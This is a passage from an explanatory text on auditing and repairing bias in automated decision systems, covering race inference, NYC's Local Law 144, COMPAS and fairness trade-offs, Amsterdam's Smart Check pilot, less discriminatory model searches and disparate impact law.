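| First lender | 40 points | 100 | 40 | 40 only |
| Second lender, favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |
| Third lender, favours A among neighbours | 30 points | 54 | 22 | −6 to 86 |

Weighting understates the gap for the third lender, the only one that favours A over B within a neighbourhood. An auditor who uses weighting, which seems the more careful method, could therefore miss part of the discrimination.

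Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which the applicants' race was known. They inferred race from location alone because the public data leave out surnames. Assigning people to their most likely group exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Requiring more certainty before classifying an applicant made the exaggeration worse. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%, and those who were still classified lived mostly in highly segregated areas.

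The last column of the table follows an approach from *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). The paper proves that inferred race generally cannot determine the size of a disparity, however many people are in the data, and recommends that auditors report the full range of values the data allow. For the second and third lenders, that range is too wide to show which group does better. Surnames can narrow the range by making the inference more accurate. If the whole range lies above zero, the auditor has shown that a disparity exists without guessing anyone's race.

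Because an AI model's decisions depend only on its inputs, weighting works if the auditor can estimate race accurately from all of those inputs. But census data do not link race to credit histories or CVs, so the auditor would need another source that does. Names and addresses also reveal little about some other characteristics, such as disability or sexual orientation.

### Who may record race and sex

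Auditors sometimes have to infer race because the law prevents organisations from recording it. US lenders may record race on mortgage applications, but Kallus and colleagues explain that they generally may not do so for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Chen and colleagues note that lenders may still ask applicants to volunteer this information for compliance testing. The general ban is meant to stop lenders from using race in their decisions, but also makes it harder to check whether they discriminate by other means.

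By contrast, from 1966, large US companies had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. On 8 December 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to end these reports, known as EEO-1, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The requirement had applied to tens of thousands of companies, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

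EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the reports raise serious constitutional concerns and are unnecessary because the agency can subpoena data when it investigates a company. She also argued that some companies had illegally used their figures to favour women and minorities in hiring and promotion. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove". Former EEOC general counsel Karla Gilbride told NPR that the reports had helped the agency decide quickly which employers to look at.

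The reports counted workers, not applicants, so they could never show a hiring tool's selection rates. They were mainly useful for deciding where to investigate. A subpoena is a poor substitute because the agency needs to suspect a company before sending one. This matters especially for AI tools, since rejected applicants rarely have enough evidence to raise that suspicion themselves.

### The European rules and the case for privacy

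European Union law generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for companies that develop "high-risk" systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, and need such data to find and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. An employer can now use the exception to test a tool it has bought. The stated reasons are that an organisation's own use of a system can introduce bias, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also exclude groups, for example from public permits. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026,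 according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide. The regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, but developers can use the exception in the meantime to prepare.

The new provision, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, sets strict conditions. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the data, protect them, control access to them, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them. Keeping the data from other parties could make it difficult to use an outside auditor, and deleting them will make it harder to check later whether the correction lasted. The article also does not require organisations to test for bias under the extended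 exception, so an employer that does not want to know about a disparity can choose not to collect the data.

Europe's data protection authorities supported the extension but wanted tight limits. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* describes their joint opinion of January 2026, which treated the extension as a central concern. They argued that exceptions to a general ban must be narrow to prevent abuse, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The final text partly reflects this by allowing the processing only where "strictly necessary" and only for biases likely to affect safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

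There are serious reasons not to collect such data. A file that links names to ethnicity, religion or health can leak, and a later owner or government can use it for another purpose. Before 1940, Dutch population registers recorded residents' religion, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Statistics can also expose people. If an audit reports that a tool rejected all three Native Hawaiian applicants, anyone who knows that a particular Native Hawaiian woman applied can tell that she was rejected.

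An applicant who discloses her ethnicity takes a personal risk, while the main benefit, a better chance of detecting a disparity, goes to her group and may come too late for her. Kallus and colleagues report that patients are reluctant to reveal their race because they fear discrimination, which is understandable even if it makes their group harder to protect.

These are good reasons to keep the data away from whoever makes the decisions and to delete them once they are no longer needed for the audit, but they are weaker reasons to collect nothing. A tool can discriminate through proxies even if nobody collects the data, and an auditor who infers ethnicity from surnames also creates sensitive data about people, often wrongly and without asking them.

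### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares sexes, racial groups and combinations of the two by dividing each group's selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

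If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scores. Suppose half of group A's 800 applicants and half of group B's 200 score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 88 from A and 12 from B, the interview rates are 11% and 6%, a ratio of 0.55.

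The rules give auditors two ways to handle small samples, and both have drawbacks. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often leave it out for Native Hawaiians and American Indians. Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Pooling gives them more cases, but one employer may set a much higher cut-off than another. A published audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies.

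An auditor with too few real records may use test data instead. About 16% of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied used test data, some of which had no clear connection to how the tool worked. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also let auditors leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the omission, and that the rules do not specify how an auditor should get access to the tool or interpret the evidence.

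For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties, and outsiders cannot see how much weight either gives its output. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

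Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. That incentive may explain why nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, since they came from the small number of employers that chose to publish. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues studied, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

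New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city relied on complaints but received only two in two years. When state auditors made test calls to complain about hiring tools, city staff misdirected 75% of them. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible problem, but the state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to audit figures in *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. A summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular difficulty spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

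The law may still have changed what some employers do. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that a few stopped using automated tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair the human recruiters were, and the law requires no audit of them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

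The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Stricter enforcement should lead employers to publish more audits, but the rules would also have to change to make those audits informative. The city could require each employer to report results for its own applicants at the cut-off it actually uses, and to send them to a public archive, as Gerchick and colleagues suggest. It may also have to revise the list of groups, because the rules take their race and sex categories from the EEO-1 report, which the EEOC has just voted to abolish.

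## Changing a model to reduce disparities

After an audit finds a disparity, a developer can change the model to reduce it. The developer must first choose which measure of disparity to reduce, because reducing one often increases another. This conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

### The COMPAS dispute

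COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, based on a questionnaire about topics such as past arrests, jobs and friends, but not race. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated.

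Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible, and that the first follows almost inevitably from the others. The argument uses four quantities, which can differ between groups:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
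- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,200 people:

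| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 300 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 420 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flags them | 280 | 140 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 280 of 600, or 47% | 140 of 900, or 16% |

A developer could equalise the false positive rates at 30% and leave the false negative rates unchanged. But then 70% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend and only 44% in the second, so a judge who treated all flagged people alike would be too harsh on the second group. The developer could instead keep PPV at 60% and lower the first group's false positive rate to 16%, but the tool would then miss 77% of that group's reoffenders.

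In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

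"Reoffending" in such data means a new arrest, so part of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from policing. It also means that neither ProPublica's figures nor Northpointe's show how well the tool predicts crime. The harm of a false positive depends on what happens to people the tool flags. Chouldechova notes that some risk tools are used to decide who gets extra support, in which case a high score may be a benefit.

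### A more general conflict

The identity applies to yes-or-no ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome should also get the same average score in both groups.

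The conflict follows from the averages. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of members who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, so

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If a tool's risk scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals the group's base rate, which is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. If people who have the outcome score 0.7 on average in both groups, people who don't have it must average 0.3 where the base rate is 50% but 0.1 where it is 25%. Those two averages can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly, scoring everyone who has the outcome 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions (calibration, equal average scores for people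 who have the outcome, and equal average scores for people who don't) only if it is close to one of those two exceptions. The result applies to human judges as well as to software.

### Whether the measures are requirements of fairness

One response is that every tool must be unfair in some way. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues instead, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, that most of these measures are not requirements of fairness at all. Suppose each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The results could look like this:

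| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Algorithm predicts heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm ignores rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. It seems perfectly fair, yet error rates and selection rates differ between the rooms, despite equal base rates, because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, only calibration within groups always holds in such cases, so he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

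Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. He also distinguishes an unfair prediction from an unfair use of one. A city worried that a congestion charge will hurt poor drivers could keep the charge and cut those drivers' income tax. Similarly, a government might keep a risk tool unchanged and change how it treats people with high scores.

The argument works against defining fairness as equal error rates, but it is less helpful for judging real systems. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the measures remain relevant to most automated decisions today and may be necessary for some. There is good reason to think so, because a credit score depends on what somebody chose to record, whereas a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the next flip. In the earlier lending example, the bank's scores were calibrated,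 but it rejected everyone in group B because their files were sparse. Better records would have changed the result, so the unequal error rates pointed to a problem the bank could fix.

The view that fairness requires calibration is also open to dispute. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfair, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

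### Three common repairs and their costs

A developer can change the data before training, the training itself, or the decisions based on the scores. The multicalibration loop is another method, but it makes scores more accurate for sub-groups and is not designed to equalize outcomes.

Reweighting makes some past records count more than others during training. In the earlier example, recruiters had approved 20% of group A and 10% of an equally able group B, or 18% of all applicants. The developer can weight each record by the share of all applicants who got that result, divided by the share in the person's own group. An approved applicant then gets a weight of 0.18/0.10, or 1.8, in group B and 0.9 in group A. A rejected applicant gets about 0.91 in group B and 1.03 in group A. In the weighted records, both groups have an approval rate of 18%, and living in the North no longer predicts approval.

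Reweighting the training data is an improvement if the recruiters were prejudiced, but if the groups really differed in ability, the model would learn something false from the weights. Reweighting also requires knowing each person's group, and because it changes only the training data, it doesn't guarantee any particular result for new applicants.

Constrained training builds the target into the model's objective. Instead of minimising errors alone, the training procedure minimises

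error rate + λ × |selection rate of A − selection rate of B|,

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The developer can see how much accuracy each reduction costs and choose a compromise. But if the model may not use group membership when it makes decisions, it has to close the gap through proxies. Suppose B's measured skills are lower on average. The model could compensate by adding points for living in the South, where 160 of B's 200 members live. The 40 members of A who live there would also get the points, while the 40 members of B in the North would not.

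Separate thresholds avoid this problem by applying a different cut-off to each group's scores. Their drawbacks can be calculated for the screening tool that advanced 160 of 800 applicants from A and 28 of 200 from B. Everyone it advanced had a 75% chance of doing the job well, and everyone it rejected had a 25% chance. If the employer has only 188 interviews, it can roughly equalise the selection rates by moving ten of them from A to B. The expected number of good workers among those interviewed then falls from 141 to 136, and ten people with a 75% chance of doing the job well lose their interviews to ten with a 25% chance.

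The employer would also have to decide which rates to equalise. The tool finds 43% of A's good applicants and 33% of B's. To reach 43% for B, the employer would have to interview about 26 more people from B, which would raise B's selection rate to 27% and leave A's at 20%. Using a person's group to set the cut-off may count as direct discrimination.

If the scores understate group B's ability, however, lowering B's threshold can correct that error and produce better hires. A developer should therefore find out why a gap exists before choosing a fix.

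### Smart Check in full

Amsterdam tried to repair its welfare model, Smart Check, before using it on real people, and the attempt is unusually well documented. The city meant the model to replace caseworkers' first screening of welfare applications. Guo and Geiger report that the city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that included an applicant's assets, previous benefit claims and number of recorded addresses. After the council of welfare recipients objected, the city used fewer inputs than planned and left out age.

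Developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how the inputs contribute to a score. They ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

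Whether the first version was biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure, as figures from Lighthouse Reports show:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating whom it flagged (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
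| Share of flagged applicants not worth investigating | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure. The figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones, so the measures were bound to conflict. These staff judgements may have been biased.

The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The drawback is that non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still be more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 28% of the Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong.

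To reduce the gap, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past applications worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. They did the opposite among applications not worth investigating. In the city's tests, the gap nearly disappeared and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The repair widened other gaps. The difference between groups in the share of flagged applicants who were not worth investigating grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked for it. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belong to more than one group, such as migrant women.

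In the live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reversed to disadvantage women and Dutch nationals. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag people with children. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, also a relative difference of 22%, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 200.

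Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that continuing with such a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

After stopping the pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, who were also biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, criticised the decision for this reason. The welfare recipients' council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Fixing the model could not have resolved this objection. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

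### Levelling down

Amsterdam could have met its target by wrongly investigating more Dutch applicants, without reducing the number of non-Dutch applicants it wrongly investigated. This would have been another case of levelling down. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) cites Mittelstadt and colleagues, who observed that methods for making models fair often have this effect.

Suppose a skin-cancer detector finds 90% of cancers on light skin and 70% on dark skin. A developer could close the gap by finding more cancers on dark skin, which may take thousands of new photographs, or by adding random errors on light skin so that the detector finds fewer there. A training procedure that optimises only for a smaller gap does nothing to prevent the second. *On Fairness and Calibration* proves that a developer who insists on calibrated scores can equalise only one type of error between groups, and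 can do no better than randomising a share of an existing model's predictions. In the cancer example, that would mean ignoring the photographs of some randomly chosen light-skinned patients.

Making a medical model less accurate for one group, just to match its accuracy for another, benefits no patient. This levelling-down objection is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a hiring tool identifies good applicants from group A more reliably than good applicants from group B, making it less reliable for A can free interviews for B. The employer gets worse workers overall, but some applicants from B gain. *Resource-constrained Fairness* makes a related distinction between unavoidable losses due to limited places and losses caused by the method used to enforce fairness.

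A proposed alternative, levelling up, sets a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. A hospital could require the detector to find at least 90% of cancers in each group, for instance by lowering the score at which it refers dark-skinned patients for a biopsy. If that raised the share of healthy dark-skinned patients referred from 5% to 15%, 100 more in every 1,000 would have a needless biopsy. Many patients would probably accept that risk to avoid a missed cancer, but the harm from the extra biopsies falls on the group that the change is meant to help.

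*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify what the minimum should apply to. A minimum selection rate can require different decisions from a minimum share of good applicants selected. *Resource-constrained Fairness* asks why a developer should not select everyone if rejection is the harm. The answer is usually that places are limited or wrong selections are costly, so a minimum has to take those limits into account.

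Another proposal keeps equality as a goal but gives each group a baseline it may not fall below. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that this combination makes levelling down impossible. If the baseline for light-skinned patients is the 90% they have now, the developer can close the gap only by improving the detector for everyone else. But if the number of interviews is fixed, setting A's baseline at its current selection rate would rule out any gain for B, so someone still has to decide whether A is entitled to that rate.

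### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Sometimes a developer can reduce a disparity without losing accuracy. Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. A model that is wrong about two of the ten is 80% accurate, and there are 45 pairs of people it could be wrong about. If it wrongly rejects two of the women, it approves one woman and three men, whereas if it wrongly rejects one woman and one man, it approves two of each.

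*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can almost always find models that perform about equally well but have different disparities. Changing the inputs, the settings or the method for filling gaps in the data produces a slightly different model. Developers already compare many versions to find the most accurate one, so they could compare disparities at the same time.

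A search for a less discriminatory alternative can work like this:

1. Train many models with different inputs, settings or random starting points.
2. Discard those that perform worse than the original by more than an agreed tolerance.
3. Measure the disparity of each remaining model on data that it did not learn from.
4. Choose the model with the smallest disparity and test it again on fresh data.

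An independent monitor carried out such a search for Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, after finding significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted the model's settings. Black and colleagues report that the monitor found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance, even though its search covered only part of the development process.

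Changing a model does not guarantee a large reduction in disparities. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, so developers have few to redistribute between groups. They also cannot tell in advance which changes will help most, and trying many of them costs money.

### How far a search can go

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) studies these limits mathematically. When groups have different base rates, a perfect model must select them at different rates, but this matters only for models that are already very accurate. In the example with 1,000 applicants, 35% of A and 32% of B would do the job well. A perfect tool would select exactly those people. Also selecting six weak applicants from B would equalise the rates at 35% with only six mistakes.

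The screening tool makes 250 mistakes, rejecting 203 good applicants and advancing 47 weak ones. The employer using it therefore can't argue that equal selection rates would necessarily make it less accurate. In practice, a tool that equalizes the rates without losing accuracy may not be available, because the calculation assumes that someone already knows who would do the job well.

Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computation, even for a firm with full information about the population. Such a firm can, however, efficiently find a model that comes very close. Laufer and colleagues describe an exact method by Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The method uses mixed-integer programming to search for the smallest disparity on a fixed dataset while limiting both false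 positives and false negatives.

A model that shows a small disparity on a fixed dataset may show a larger one on new data. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of six percentage points, and chance in the test data adds an independent error, typically about two points, to each measurement. The lowest measured gap will be about one point, although the model with that gap is no fairer than the others. Companies could exploit this to make a model look fairer than it is, which researchers call D-hacking.

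People challenging a company could also exploit chance. Once the company has used its model, a challenger can see who applied and design a rule around those people. Laufer and colleagues show that, if no two applicants are identical, some rule will always have perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. Such a rule could memorise the past records and select everyone else. They therefore argue that a court should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on new people, which is partly a matter of judgement.

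To see how much a simple search achieves, researchers retrained models on random resamples of their data and, out of 100 models, picked the one with the smallest disparity. For models that used US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, the search reduced the gap in selection rates on new data by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about one for random forests, which combine many trees. It made the random forests slightly more useful and the logistic regression slightly less so. The search produced no reliable improvement on a smaller German credit dataset, where the models had little disparity to begin with.

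For random forests, the chosen model had the smallest disparity on new data only 37% of the time. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish companies for this.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether an alternative exists, given limited data. It counts a model as an alternative only if the model is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. This definition rules out levelling down, but it also excludes a model that greatly helps one group and is slightly less accurate for the other.

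### Searches at US lenders

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, about how US lenders test for discrimination. Many described searching for less discriminatory models, but most relied on removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This works poorly when several inputs are proxies for the same group. A few lenders trained thousands of models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which uses mortgage lending as its example, recommends comparing different types of model as well.

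Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models because they fear that using it would be direct discrimination. Some developers learn only that their model failed a test, so they have to guess how to fix it. One lender gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it, because repeated use could indirectly reveal applicants' race. The interviews also suggest that testing mostly covers race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too.

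Lenders disagree most about how much performance to give up for a fairer model. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), some accept a model within one or two percentage points of the original, some accept one within the original's margin of error, and some accept any model that beats an earlier version of their system. Others accept almost no loss. One person told Black and colleagues that modellers had treated a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates such a decline in ordinary use will find it hard to justify rejecting a fairer model over a smaller loss.

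## Legal tests for discrimination without intent

Lenders look for less discriminatory models partly because US law has long allowed claims over unintended disparities. The rule began in employment law in 1971, and European Union law has a similar one. Since April 2025 the US government has been trying to abandon it.

### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

Before 1965, the electricity company Duke Power employed Black workers at a North Carolina plant only in its labour department. The best-paid jobs there paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments, where only white people worked. On 2 July 1965, the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two general aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high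 school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined earlier without diplomas were doing the same jobs well.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that the company had not adopted its job requirements in order to discriminate, but still ruled against it. The Court held that an employer could not keep a requirement that shut out Black workers if the requirement had no demonstrable connection to the job.

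The Court made such claims harder to win in 1989. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the test into Title VII, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A claim now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
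3. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

A worker normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparate impact. This is difficult with a model that combines hundreds of inputs, but a court can treat the whole process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose screening tool counts as an employment test therefore cannot correct a disparate impact by setting separate thresholds for men and women.

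### The test applied to 1,000 applicants

The best-known benchmark for the first step is the four-fifths rule, from the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, reproduced in the eCFR. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose groups A and B in the earlier example are men and women. The tool advanced 20% of the men and 14% of the women, a ratio of 0.70, so it fails the rule. It advanced 28 women to interviews, four fewer than the 32 (16%) needed to pass.

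The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. They often look for a difference of at least two or three standard deviations. Here the difference is 1.94 standard deviations, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule but narrowly passes the statistical test. A larger employer could get the opposite result. If it advanced 20% of 8,000 men and 17% of 2,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the difference would be about three standard deviations.

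At the second step, the employer has to show that the tool is related to the job. The 1978 guidelines describe three ways to do this, and EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* covers each. Criterion-related validity means that people with higher scores do better at work. Content validity means the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a trait the job needs. The screening tool has good evidence of criterion-related validity, since 75% of the people it advances would do the job well, compared with 25% of those it rejects.

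Barocas and Selbst warned that training produces a model that predicts its label, so an employer with a sensible label will often pass the second step even if biased or incomplete records caused the disparity. Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that a correlation should not be enough. Kim would require the employer to show that no flaw in the data or the model's construction is biasing the results.

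If the employer passes the second step, the women need to find an alternative tool. Suppose they find one that would advance 152 men (19%) and 36 women (18%), and that would select as many people who would do the job well as the employer's tool does. If the employer refuses to switch, it loses, even though its own tool is valid. Rejected applicants rarely have what they need to find such an alternative when they first complain, because it requires access to applicants' records and probably to the model.

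### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

Under EU law, an organisation must justify any apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" that would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. It must show that the measure pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The EU's ban on ethnic discrimination can also protect people outside the disadvantaged ethnic group. In Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, but at normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could rely on the ban because the practice put her at the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. A model that penalises a postcode can likewise hurt people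 who live among a protected group without belonging to it.

The Court has no four-fifths rule. A 1999 case concerned a British law that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Under that law, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought this gap did not look large enough to indicate discrimination, but added that a smaller disparity could be enough if it persisted for a long time. A European court could therefore decide that the screening tool's ratio of 0.70 is insufficient evidence of discrimination after one round of hiring but sufficient after ten.

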